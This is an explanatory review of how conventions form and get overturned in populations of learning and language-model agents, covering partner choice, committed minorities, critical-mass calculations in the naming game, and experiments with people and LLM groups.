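# Convention change in multi-agent populations with partner choice and outside enforcement

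## The question, the coordination game and what counts as keeping a convention

A convention is a way of acting that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as the others do, although another way would work as well. Examples include driving on the right and greeting people with a handshake rather than a bow. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its standard form in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Computer scientists also use it, because software agents that work together need common names, formats and procedures, and often no central authority sets them.

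Sometimes an outsider wants a population to use a different convention. Suppose a few hundred software agents, each working for a different firm, exchange orders in data format A. Format B would work just as well, but everyone uses A. Then a large buyer arrives whose agents accept only B. An order succeeds only if both sides use the same format. If the agents must trade with whomever they meet, each meeting with the buyer gives them a reason to switch to B. But if they can choose their partners, they can trade among themselves and avoid the buyer. Does this choice let the population keep format A, and under what conditions does it fail to do so?

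Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, point out that groups of agents built on language models already operate in finance, defence and personal assistance. Who deals with whom in these systems depends partly on the designers and partly on how agents look for partners to delegate tasks to.

### The coordination game

The smallest model of the format problem is a game with two players and two actions. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Understanding The Impact of Partner Choice on Cooperation and Social Norms*, gave their learning agents these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

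| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

A match on either format is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its action alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis also required that the followers of a convention want the others to follow it, and that an alternative could have served the same purpose. The format game meets both conditions.

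Now let the agents meet at random, and let *p* be the share of an agent's partners who use A. Playing A earns 5*p* per meeting on average, and playing B earns 5(1 − *p*). A is the better choice when 5*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2. An agent therefore does best to follow whatever more than half of its partners do. If nine partners in ten use A, then A earns 4.5 per meeting and B earns 0.5. An agent that switches to B alone loses most of its payoff, so a convention that nearly everyone follows needs no enforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden also treats conventions as arrangements that, once established, can resist agents who try to start another.

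A committed agent always plays one convention and never learns, so low payoffs do not deter it. Researchers also call it an influencer, a zealot or a fixed strategy agent. By the arithmetic above, committed agents would have to make up more than half of a learning agent's partners before it gained by switching. Fewer can be enough to overturn the convention, because real learners judge from small samples. For example, if an agent copies the majority of its last five partners and a quarter of the population plays B, it will see three or more Bs about one time in ten and switch for a while. Each switch makes other agents more likely to meet a B user. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention. Researchers have to measure it because the one-half rule describes a single agent's best choice and does not predict whether the population will switch.

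With partner choice, *p* is the share of A users among an agent's own partners, which can differ from their share of the population. Suppose a fifth of the population uses A. Under random matching, an A user earns 1 per meeting on average and could earn 4 by switching. If it can always find another A user, its *p* rises from a fifth to 1 while the population share stays the same. It then earns 5 per meeting and has no reason to switch.

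Random matching, by contrast, pushes everyone towards one convention. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) reviews earlier models in which randomly paired players settled on a single one. It adds that two conventions can coexist on some fixed networks if the players make no random mistakes, so a divided population does not by itself prove that partner choice was at work.

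### The agents that play it

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with some tendency to play each action and becomes more likely to repeat actions that have brought high rewards, without needing to understand the game. In Zschache's model, the agents know only their own past actions and rewards, not the payoff table or what their partners chose. One time in ten they pick an action at random to keep exploring.

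In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave each language-model agent a text prompt that set out the rules, listed the agent's most recent meetings (usually five) with the points from each, and asked for a name from a list. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The penalty is the same for both choices, so the threshold stays at one half. Language models can favour one name even when the payoffs give them no reason to, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that they remain an unreliable tool for simulating societies. Researchers who want to predict what populations of language-model agents will do need to measure this bias as well.

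### Conventions and norms

Unlike a convention, a norm is a rule of conduct backed by approval, disapproval or sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes the two by self-interest. Someone who uses the same sign language as everyone else serves their own immediate interest, whereas someone who keeps a norm of cooperation often gives up a gain. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people keep a norm because they expect others to keep it and believe others expect the same of them and may punish a breach. For a convention such as driving on one side of the road, expecting others to follow it can be enough, according to the summary of her view in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*.

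The boundary between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one frustrates everybody and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make sanctions part of what a convention is. The difference matters in practice for the format case. An agent that drops A loses matches without anyone deciding to punish it, whereas punishment for breaking a norm depends on someone whom an outsider can hire, pay or replace.

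Multi-agent research often ignores the distinction between norms and conventions. Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, reserve "norm" for behaviour enforced by punishment. Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, note that many papers use the two words interchangeably, but use "norm" for behaviour that is not enforced by punishment. Anastassacos and colleagues also call A and B norms, but players who mismatch in their coordination game only miss the payoff, so their findings from that game concern conventions.

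### What the outsider can do, and what the agents can do

Outside enforcement is pressure from an outsider to adopt the rival convention. The outsider can set a fixed example, as when the buyer's agents use B in every meeting. It can use sanctions or rewards, as when the buyer fines users of A or pays a bonus for B. It can also impose a rule, as when the operator of the trading platform orders everyone to use B. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this last route prescriptive, and contrast it with conventions that emerge from the agents' own dealings. Mixed cases are common. Marchant and colleagues treat inserting committed agents as equivalent to paying some individuals to act in a certain way, and those who are paid then set a fixed example for their neighbours.

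Whether agents can avoid these forms of enforcement by choosing different partners depends on which agents the enforcement affects. If the buyer's demand affects only the agents that trade with it, an agent can avoid the demand by trading with someone else. Changing partners doesn't help an agent avoid a platform-wide fine on format A, because an agent using that format pays the fine whoever its partner is.

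Partner choice means that an agent can pick whom to interact with. It does not imply a right of refusal, which would let the agent turn down or leave a partner that picked it. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent picked partners but could not reject an agent that picked it.

A small calculation shows why the gap matters. Take an agent that must use one format with everybody. Each round it picks one A user, and B users pick it *k* times. The share of A among its partners is then 1/(1 + *k*). With one unwanted caller per round the share is exactly one half, and with two it is a third, so the agent does better to switch to B although it chose an A user every single time. Picking alone protects it only while unwanted callers are fewer than the partners it picks. (An agent that could handle both formats would escape the problem, at the cost of maintaining both.)

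Leaving a partner matters most when ties last. Network models usually represent this as rewiring, in which an agent cuts its tie to one partner and forms a tie to another. Rewiring does not always favour the old convention. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite two earlier projects that used it to dissolve local conventions and bring the whole population onto a single one.

### Held, replaced or split

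The incumbent convention is the one the population follows before the outsider acts. A contest between it and a rival can end in three ways. The incumbent has *held* if it stays in general use, the rival has *replaced* it if the rival comes into general use, and the population has *split* if it divides into groups with different conventions.

Studies set different numerical thresholds for what counts as "general." A common criterion in multi-agent research, which Marchant and colleagues trace to James Kittock, is that 90 percent of the agents choose the same action, leaving out committed agents and random exploration. Flint Ashery and colleagues declared a convention overturned when 95 percent of recent meetings ended in a match, and Passaro and colleagues defined consensus as a success rate above 98 percent. *Indirect tipping* (2026) also uses 98 percent, but applies it to the average probability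 that an uncommitted agent will produce the rival convention.

The share of agents using a convention and the rate of successful coordination are different measures. If a share *x* of a randomly mixing population uses B and the rest use A, two agents match with probability *x*² + (1 − *x*)². At 90 percent adoption of B, the success rate is only 82 percent, and a 95 percent success rate requires about 97 percent adoption.

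Partner choice makes the success rate misleading. Two groups that deal only with their own members match almost every time, so a population split in half between two conventions would pass a test that defines consensus as a 98 percent success rate. Anastassacos and colleagues observed something close to this. Towards the end of their runs without outsiders, almost all agents dealt exclusively with their own group. A test of partner choice therefore has to count how many agents use each convention, excluding the committed agents.

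A convention can lose followers and still count as having held rather than split. When Marchant and colleagues converted 50 of 1,000 agents on a random network to a rival convention, the incumbent lost more than those 50 followers but then stabilised, so it held. "Held" always means that the convention lasted for the period observed, which varies between studies. For most of their models, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the rival 30 rounds to win, each with as many meetings as there are agents, whereas Passaro and colleagues let a game run for up to 100,000.

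A split is the hardest outcome to grade. Suppose 200 trading agents divide evenly between A and B. As long as each half trades internally, every agent earns 5 per meeting, and the A users have kept both their format and their income. If a common task then requires all 200 to meet at random, about half the meetings fail and the average drops to 2.5. The same split is a successful defence for the A users and a breakdown for an operator who needs any agent to be able to reach any other.

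Researchers disagree about how to judge a lasting split between conventions. Marchant and colleagues describe lasting secondary conventions as obstacles to full adoption, while Anastassacos and colleagues treat the survival of a second group as resistance to outside influence. Anyone who calls a split good or bad therefore has to say for whom. It also helps to report both how strongly agents conform to their local convention and how much behaviour varies across the whole system, as Hu and Leung do in work that Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss.

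### Established start and open start

A study has an established start if the population already follows one convention when the outsider appears, and an open start if the agents have not yet settled on one. The start can determine whether the same outsider is decisive or negligible. For example, if ten committed B users join 100 learners who are evenly divided between A and B, an A user meets B users about 55 percent of the time and does better by switching to B. If all 100 learners already use A, an A user meets B users only about 9 percent of the time and does better by keeping A.

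Marchant and colleagues noted in 2015 that earlier work had introduced committed agents at the beginning of a simulation, to steer a convention that was still forming. They ran their own simulation for 5,000 time steps before intervening. *Convention Emergence and Destabilisation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Marchant, 2017) distinguishes early from late interventions and stresses that they call for different methods. Experiments with people can cover both phases in sequence. In one described in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), groups first agreed on a name, and then computer bots making up 15 to 35 percent of a group pushed a different one.

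With language models, researchers usually establish the starting convention by writing it into the agents' memories. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled each agent's memory with a record of successful coordination on one name before adding committed agents. They used separate runs with empty memories to study how a convention forms. A written history does not guarantee a stable convention. Agents running one of their models, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weaker of two names even with no committed agents present. A test of resistance therefore needs a control run without the outsider. Otherwise, researchers may credit the outsider with a change that would have happened anyway.

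Partner choice makes it even harder to apply results from an open start to a settled one, or the reverse. In a settled population, every A user has plenty of A partners to choose from, which should help A persist. But A users have also never had a reason to learn to avoid B users, and they may learn too slowly once the outsider arrives. Anastassacos and colleagues used an open start, in which agents began with random tendencies. They showed that a group of A users can form and survive while outsiders push B, but they did not test whether a population that had already settled on A would have kept it.

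## The 2019 experiment: fifty learning agents and five fixed outsiders

In February 2019 Anastassacos and colleagues posted an experiment that has most of what a test of partner choice needs: a coordination game, agents that learn, runs with and without partner choice, and a few outsiders who always play B. Other researchers can use the design as a template, but the results support less than Anastassacos and colleagues concluded, mainly because the agents had not yet settled on a convention when they met the outsiders.

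### How an episode works

Fifty agents play the format game. Each agent has two policies, which are sets of probabilities that it adjusts as it learns. The selection policy gives the chance of picking each of the other agents, and the playing policy gives the chance of playing A or B. Both start out random, so at first some agents lean towards A and others towards B. The agents can see a record of the last ten interactions.

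With partner choice, an episode runs like this:

1. An agent picks a partner according to its selection policy. The partner cannot decline.
2. Both agents play A or B according to their playing policies.
3. Each agent receives 5 points if the actions match and 0 if they don't.
4. The agents use the points they earned to update their policies.

Without partner choice, the simulation assigns a random partner in the first step, and the agent learns only how to play.

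The agents learn by REINFORCE, a method that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The simplest case is an agent whose playing policy has a single adjustable parameter. Let *q* be its probability of playing B, let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the average payoffs of the two actions against its current partners, and let α be the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The average change in the parameter per meeting is then

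α · *q*(1 − *q*) · (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>).

The agent drifts towards whichever action has the higher payoff, even if the difference is small, and it drifts faster the more undecided it is. At *q* = 0.5 the middle term is 0.25, and at *q* = 0.01 it is about 0.01. For the same difference in payoffs, an undecided agent therefore moves about 25 times as fast as one that already plays A 99 percent of the time. This difference in speed matters when applying the results to a settled population.

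The coordination runs lasted 10,000 episodes, but the paper is unclear about how many interactions each episode included. In the description of the method, each agent chooses a partner once per episode. In the results, each agent has five turns, which makes 250 interactions per episode. A full run would total 500,000 interactions by the first account and 2.5 million by the second. The paper also lists two sets of learning rates and does not state how many times each condition was run. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try several versions.

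### What the agents settled on

| Condition | Random matching | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, no outsiders | One convention | Two groups of similar size |
| B earns 4 or 3 instead of 5 | Everyone plays A | A larger A group and a smaller B group |
| Five outsiders always play B | Everyone plays B | Two groups, with an early gain for B |

With equal rewards and no outsiders, randomly matched agents all ended up with the same convention, while agents that could choose their partners split into two groups early in the run. An agent that leans towards A earns more reward when it happens to pick another agent that leans the same way, so it picks such partners more often. Once most of its partners play A, playing A earns it even more reward, so its choice of partners and its choice of convention reinforce each other.

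Random matching also took noticeably longer to produce conformity, probably because of how the agents learn. In an evenly divided population with random partners, A and B both earn 2.5 points per meeting, so agents have no reason to favor either until chance gives one a lead. With partner choice, an agent that has found a group of A users earns nearly 5 points from A and almost nothing from B, so it quickly settles on A.

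Anastassacos and colleagues then reduced the payoff for matching on B. If a match on B earns 4 points, A is the better choice when more than four-ninths of an agent's partners play A. If it earns 3, the threshold falls to three-eighths. An evenly divided population is above both thresholds, and under random matching every agent ended up playing A. The researchers remarked on how consistently such a small change had this effect.

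With partner choice, fewer agents played B, but a B group survived, and it was smaller when the reward was lower. Its size varied more between runs because it depended on whether B users found one another early. The group's survival lowered the population's average income. For example, if 15 of the 50 agents stay with a B worth 4 points, the average falls from 5 points per meeting to 4.7.

Why would an agent stay in a group that earns 4 when another group earns 5? To gain from leaving, it has to change its partner and its action together. A B user that picks an A user but still plays B gets 0. It also gets 0 if it plays A with one of its usual partners. Suppose it tries a new kind of partner one time in 20 and, independently, a new action one time in 20. In 400 meetings it will make both changes about once and earn 5, but it will make only one of them about 38 times and earn nothing. Its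 experience tells it to stay where it is. (This assumes that the agent does not adapt its action to the partner it has picked.)

The third condition added five outsiders that always played B. Under random matching, the learners rarely met them, but B was clearly ahead after about 4,000 episodes, and no learner still played A after 10,000. With partner choice, B gained followers at first. Then the learners that had done better with other partners stopped choosing the outsiders, and after that agents joined the two groups at about the same rate.

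### Why five agents can move fifty

Five outsiders can have this effect because a small push can tip a population that starts out evenly divided. The paper does not make clear whether the five are part of the population of 50 or additional to it, but B's share is about 55 percent either way. If they join 50 evenly divided learners, 30 of the 55 agents play B. If they replace five of the 50, the expected number is 27.5 out of 50. At that share, a learner earns about 2.7 points per meeting from B and 2.3 from A.

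The real tilt may have been smaller, because the outsiders could not pick partners themselves. If the same restriction applied under random matching, a learner met an outsider only when it drew one, and only other learners could draw it. B's share of its meetings would then be between 52 and 53 percent, giving B an advantage of about a quarter of a point.

Even a small advantage grows as learners respond to it. Once ten of the 25 A users have switched to B, 40 of the 55 agents play B. B then earns about 3.6 points per meeting and A about 1.4. By then, the ten learners who switched contribute more to B's lead than the five outsiders do.

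Chance can produce a lead of the same size. Suppose each of the 50 learners is equally likely to begin with a preference for A or B. In about one run in four, at least 28 will prefer A, which puts A ahead even with the five outsiders counted on B's side. Without any outsiders, B should still win about half of the randomly matched runs, so a single run that ends with everyone on B is weak evidence that the outsiders caused it. The paper refers to variance in its results, which implies repeated runs, but without the number of runs a reader cannot tell how often B would have won by luck.

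By the same arithmetic, reducing B's reward to 4 in an evenly divided population gives A a lead of half a point per meeting, while five outsiders give B a lead of up to about half a point. Under random matching, each of these changes moved the whole population. Under partner choice, Anastassacos and colleagues found that the outsiders affected the outcome less than small changes in the reward did. An agent can avoid an outsider by choosing another partner, but it receives the lower reward for B in every match on B, whoever its partner is.

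### Does partner choice let agents resist an outsider?

The authors concluded that agents with partner choice can sustain their norms (by which they mean conventions) and resist agents who play a fixed strategy. They added that free choice of partners makes it harder to influence or regulate a society "through assimilation or supervision". VentureBeat repeated both claims in its report on the paper but did not mention how few outsiders the authors had tested or that these outsiders could not approach anyone.

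Partner choice is an obstacle to getting every agent to use B, because a group of A users persisted despite the outsiders only where agents could choose their partners.

But the experiment appears to have started with no established convention, so "resistance to change" is a misleading name for what happened. Agents with partner choice split into two groups whether there were no outsiders or five.

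Repeating the experiment with a settled population and the same five outsiders would probably not show whether partner choice protects an established convention. When all the learners play A, five outsiders are too few to give an A user a reason to switch, even under random matching. An A user also rarely tries B, so its playing policy hardly changes. The population would therefore very likely keep A even without partner choice. A useful test needs enough outsiders to overturn A under random matching.

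Such a test also has to create the settled population first, because agents that can choose partners from the beginning form two groups instead of settling on one convention. Researchers could use an approach suggested by the experiment: match the agents at random and reward B less until everyone plays A, then restore equal rewards, allow partner choice and bring in the outsiders. They would also need a run with partner choice but no outsiders, to check that A stays in use without them.

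The outsiders were also unusually easy to avoid, because a learner that stopped picking them never met them again. Real promoters of a convention, such as a large buyer looking for suppliers, also approach others themselves. Suppose each of the five outsiders could pick a partner five times per episode, as the learners do. If they spread their 25 picks evenly, they would meet each of the 50 learners once every two episodes. An A user that makes five picks within its group and is picked five times by it would still have about 95 percent of its meetings with A users. But if the outsiders all picked the same learner every time, 25 of its 35 meetings would be with B users, and it would do better to switch. The outsiders might then convert the group one agent at a time, though the experiment did not test this.

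Learners could not refuse a partner either, but in this game that probably did little harm. A learner that plays B earns nothing when it picks an A user, so it soon has reason to stop. A committed agent doesn't learn from the lost points and would keep picking A users, so the ability to refuse matters more once outsiders can choose their partners.

The design does not fully support the claim about regulation and supervision. The five agents set an example but did not inspect or fine anyone or issue a rule, and learners could avoid their influence completely by choosing other partners.

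Finally, the paper reports results for only one number of outsiders, which made up 9 or 10 percent of the agents. A population could look stable with that many outsiders but change its convention with slightly more, so results for a single number can't establish that it is safe.

### When a smaller group counts as survival

The paper's conclusion about rewards seems to contradict its results. According to the discussion section, when a convention became less rewarding, partner choice "on its own was not sufficient to sustain it". Yet in the runs with a lower reward for B, a group of B users lasted to the end if agents could choose partners, and disappeared if they couldn't.

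Both statements can be true if "sustain" means keeping a convention as common as it was before. B failed by that standard because its group shrank. If "sustain" means that some agents keep using the convention among themselves, B survived because of partner choice. The paper seems to apply the stricter standard to the cut in rewards and the looser one to the outsiders. It counts the remaining A group as resistance when outsiders promoted B, but does not count the remaining B group as resistance when the reward for B fell. The population split in both cases, and the useful difference between them is the size of the groups.

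The reward experiment has the same limitation as the one with outsiders. The paper introduces it with the example of a trend that people suddenly find less attractive, which would mean changing the reward after a convention had formed. But it describes the result as the norm that emerges under the new rewards, so the agents apparently faced unequal rewards from the start. If so, the result shows that a less rewarding convention can gain a foothold, but not whether an established convention would survive a cut in its reward.

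### The same agents in a prisoner's dilemma

The paper's other experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Without further incentives, the agents learned to defect whether or not they could choose partners.

Anastassacos and colleagues then added a norm in the strict sense, a penalty for defecting that grows as cooperation spreads. They set its strength to 1/35. With random partners, too few agents cooperated early on to make the penalty strong, and defection prevailed. With partner choice, cooperators found one another, the penalty grew, and defectors began to change their behaviour after about 2,000 episodes. By the end, all 250 interactions in an episode were cooperative. This was another open start, since the agents had no habit of cooperating or defecting when the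 penalty took effect.

Partner choice therefore divided the population in the coordination game, where A users want to meet A users and B users want to meet B users. It united the population in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators and defectors both want to meet cooperators, so defectors lose partners and have a reason to change. The penalty also applied to every defector, whoever its partner was. In this game, partner choice made enforcement more effective, contrary to what the paper's remark about regulation suggests.

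Being unable to refuse a partner did more harm in this game because defectors gain by picking cooperators. In some reported cases, only small groups of cooperators found each other and exploitation continued. A right of refusal was expected to prevent this, but was left for future work.

### What later work kept and tested

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), the later version of the paper for the 2020 AAAI conference, keeps only the prisoner's dilemma and uses a different learning method. It omits the coordination experiments, including the outsiders, the unequal rewards and the two coexisting conventions. The claim that partner choice protects agents from outsiders therefore rests on the first preprint and has no support from a peer-reviewed version.

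Later researchers have mostly followed the work on cooperation. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), the latter also a co-author of the 2019 experiment, write that several studies have confirmed the value of partner selection in populations of learning agents. Those studies do not repeat the 2019 coordination game. Dasgupta and Musolesi also caution that partner selection and reputation help cooperation in small groups but have a negligible effect in larger populations. It is unknown whether the same is true of protecting a convention, and the 2019 experiment used a small population of 50 agents.

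The experiment with the five outsiders appears to have no published replication. *Curiosity-Driven Partner Selection Accelerates Convention Emergence in Language Games* (Leung, Turrini and Nowé, 2025) is the nearest independent test. In it, 100 agents developed a shared vocabulary of 100 words for 100 concepts. In each meeting, a speaker gave a word for a concept and a listener guessed the concept. Both gained a point if the guess was right and lost one if it was wrong. Each agent kept a running estimate of how well it did with every possible partner and used these estimates to choose whom to meet. The study had an open start and no outsiders, so it bears only on whether partner choice divides a population.

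Leung and colleagues set a number, τ, that controlled how the agents used those estimates. Each agent *i* chose partner *j* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>τ*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is *i*'s estimate for *j*. When τ is positive, agents prefer partners they have understood. When it is zero, they choose at random, and when it is negative, they prefer partners they have misunderstood.

With a positive τ, the population developed many separate languages. This agrees with the 2019 result, in which agents that learned to pick successful matches split into groups. With a negative τ, agents sought out misunderstandings, and the population reached a common language sooner than under random matching. On average over 100 simulations, 95 percent of the agents shared one vocabulary after about 210,000 rounds, compared with 255,000 under random matching. The gap was much larger when agents could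 deal only with their neighbours on a small-world network, which has mostly local ties and a few long-distance ones. After 300,000 rounds, 79 percent of the agents that sought out misunderstandings shared a vocabulary, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the randomly matched ones.

Leung and colleagues let agents choose partners while learning but tested them in random pairs, which avoids the misleading success rates of closed groups. Early in the runs, agents did better with their chosen partners than in the random tests, showing that local dialects had formed.

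In the format example, then, giving agents a choice of partners does not by itself protect format A. Agents that look for easy matches will tend to form separate groups, and A users can keep using A within one of them. Agents designed to seek out failed matches will keep returning to the B users, and partner choice then helps bring everyone onto one format.

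## Measuring how many outsiders overturn a convention when nobody can choose partners

A test of partner choice has to start by measuring how many outsiders it takes to overturn a settled convention when nobody can choose partners, since the five in the 2019 experiment would probably be too few. Suppose a population under random matching gives up format A once 15 percent of its members are committed to format B. If researchers then allow partner choice, add 10 percent outsiders and see A survive, they learn nothing about partner choice, because A would have survived anyway. Survival at 20 percent would be evidence that partner choice protects A. If partner choice raises the critical mass from 15 to 30 percent, the difference measures that protection.

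Published thresholds for overturning a convention range from zero to the entire population, depending on the agents, the two conventions and who meets whom, so no standard figure can replace this measurement.

### The procedure

Passaro and colleagues describe a version that other researchers can copy. They simulated populations of 10,000 agents and searched for the critical mass as follows:

1. Fill every agent's memory with successful meetings on A, so that the population starts from a settled convention.
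2. Make a fixed share of the population committed to B.
3. Run the simulation until the other agents switch to B or time runs out, and repeat this 200 times.
4. If B wins fewer than half of the runs, try a larger share. If it wins more than half, try a smaller one. Keep halving the gap until it is no wider than one percentage point.

The critical mass is the smallest share of outsiders at which at least half of the runs flip. Starting from a range of 0 to 100 percent, the search takes about seven rounds of 200 runs each, or 1,400 runs for one pair of conventions in one direction. With 200 runs, the measured flip rate will usually be between 43 and 57 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. That is accurate enough if the flip rate rises steeply near the threshold, as it does in large populations.

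The search should include the control run without outsiders, because Passaro and colleagues found that the starting convention collapsed on its own in 15 of their conditions. Researchers should also swap the two conventions and repeat the search, because the threshold for replacing A with B can differ greatly from the threshold for replacing B with A.

### The two-word naming game

Much of the theory of critical mass comes from the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two words. Each agent carries a list that contains A, B or both. One conversation goes like this:

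1. The simulation picks a speaker at random, and then a listener.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has two.
3. If the listener already has that word, both agents keep it and delete the other one.
4. If the listener doesn't have the word, it adds it to its list.

Committed agents take part in conversations like everyone else, but their lists always contain only B. There are no payoffs. An A user that hears B adds it to its list and becomes undecided. If it hears B again before it settles back on A, it drops A.

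The study had an established start: every uncommitted agent began with A alone. Let *p* be the share of committed agents, *a* the share that knows only A, *b* the share of uncommitted agents that knows only B, and *m* the share that knows both. In a very large population that mixes at random, these shares change at the following rates, where one unit of time contains as many conversations as there are agents:

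d*a*/d*t* = *m*² + *am* − *ab* − *pa*

d*b*/d*t* = *m*² + *bm* − *ab* + (3/2)*pm*

(Xie and colleagues use the letters the other way round, with A for the committed agents' word.)

In the first equation, *m*² counts conversations between two undecided agents. Half of these end on A, and each of those produces two A users. The term *am* is the net gain from conversations between A users and undecided agents. A loses *ab* when ordinary B users speak to A users, and *pa* when committed agents do.

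The second equation is the first with A and B swapped, except for its last term. Committed agents never pick up A, so B loses no users when A users speak to them. Committed agents also win over undecided agents by saying B to them and, half as often, by recognising B when an undecided agent says it. Together, these give the factor of 3/2.

From these equations, Xie and colleagues calculated a critical mass of 9.79 percent. This is far below the one-half rule for agents that weigh payoffs, because agents in the naming game weigh neither payoffs nor past encounters. Two conversations can be enough to convert an agent, however many A users it met before.

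### Why the incumbent collapses suddenly

A population can come to rest only where both rates are zero. One such state always exists, with everyone on B. Xie and colleagues showed that any others must satisfy

*z*³ − (2 − *p*/2)*z* + 1 + *p*/2 = 0,

where *z* is the square root of *a*. Below the critical mass, this equation has two usable solutions. One is a stable state in which most agents still know only A. The other is a tipping state: a population slightly on one side of it returns to A, and a population slightly on the other side goes over to B. Solving the equation for several values of *p* shows how the two approach each other:

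| Committed agents | A-only share in the stable state | A-only share in the tipping state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |
| More | None | None |

At 9.79 percent the two states merge, and above that share neither exists, so the population can settle only on B. The A-only share falls from 65 percent to zero without settling at any level in between. Tracking only how many agents use A would give little warning of this drop. With 9 percent committed agents, almost three-quarters of the population still know only A, and one more percentage point of committed agents is enough to eliminate it.

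In a population of limited size, a run of chance meetings can also push the agents past the tipping state when there are fewer committed agents than the critical mass. Xie and colleagues found that the expected time to overturn the convention grows exponentially with population size below the critical mass, but only logarithmically above it. Below the critical mass, a small group can therefore lose a convention that a large group with the same share of committed agents would keep for longer than anyone could observe.

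The threshold appears under more than one set of rules, but its value varies. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters and still found a critical mass, with fast change above it and exponentially slow change below. Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*, found a tipping point in a variant where only the listener updates its list. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold lies between 10 and 40 percent if some individuals are more committed than others.

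### How memory length moves the threshold

An agent in the naming game remembers hardly anything. Agents with longer memories are harder to convert, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose each uncommitted agent plays whatever most of its last *M* partners played. Let *x* be the share of all agents, committed ones included, that play B at a given moment, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance that most of *M* randomly drawn partners played B. The population is at rest when

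*x* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*F*(*x*), or equivalently *p* = (*x* − *F*(*x*)) / (1 − *F*(*x*)).

The critical mass is the largest value this expression reaches while *x* is below one half. With more committed agents than that, the population can't settle with A in the majority.

| Partners remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |
| Very many | Approaches 50% |

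If agents copy their last partner, any committed group will eventually overturn the convention. With a very long memory, an agent's sample reflects the true share of B users, and the threshold approaches the one-half rule. A longer memory protects the existing convention because agents less often mistake a local run of B users for a majority.

The calculation assumes that agents weigh all their memories equally and have no preference between A and B. Language models may not meet either assumption, so these figures explain the direction of the effect but don't predict the threshold of any real system. Passaro and colleagues kept memory at five meetings throughout and listed this as a limitation.

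### Experiments with people

In the best-known experiment with people, published by Damon Centola and colleagues in 2018, bots pushed a new name on groups whose members had already agreed on another among themselves. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, 194 participants in ten groups played a repeated online game about naming a face, and each group faced a different share of bots.

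Researchers usually summarise the result as a critical mass of 25 percent. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gives the transition more precisely as between 21 and 25 percent. The groups had about 19 participants on average, so adding or removing one bot changed the bots' share by roughly five percentage points. Ten groups, each tested at one share, also aren't enough to determine the share at which half of all groups would flip. The experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can replace a convention among people, but weaker evidence that the threshold is 25 percent rather than, say, 20 or 30.

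Another experiment suggests that the tipping point varies between groups. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler showed in 2021 that researchers can predict a group's tipping point for norm change by measuring certain features of the group. If they are right, researchers who want a baseline for a particular group should measure that group instead of using Centola's figure.

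Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite 30 to 40 percent for changes in gender conventions among company leaders, and as little as 0.3 percent for some linguistic and social changes. In these cases nobody controls who meets whom or what else changes at the same time, so the figures are hard to compare with experimental thresholds.

### Populations of language models

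Flint Ashery and colleagues were the first to bring the committed-minority test to language models, in groups of 24 or 48 agents that chose between the names Q and M. They call M the strong convention, because groups that started with empty memories settled on it more often. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn each one:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M (strong) | To overturn Q (weak) |
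|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Reports of this experiment often say that overturning a convention took between 2 and 67 percent committed agents. The lower figure is one Llama 3 agent among 48 and comes from three runs, whereas the other models had ten runs per experiment. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three meetings instead of five, and a shorter memory makes a convention easier to overturn. The range therefore reflects differences in setup as well as between models. Llama 3 groups needed six times as many committed agents to give up M as to give up Q, and this comparison is more reliable because the setup was the same in both directions.

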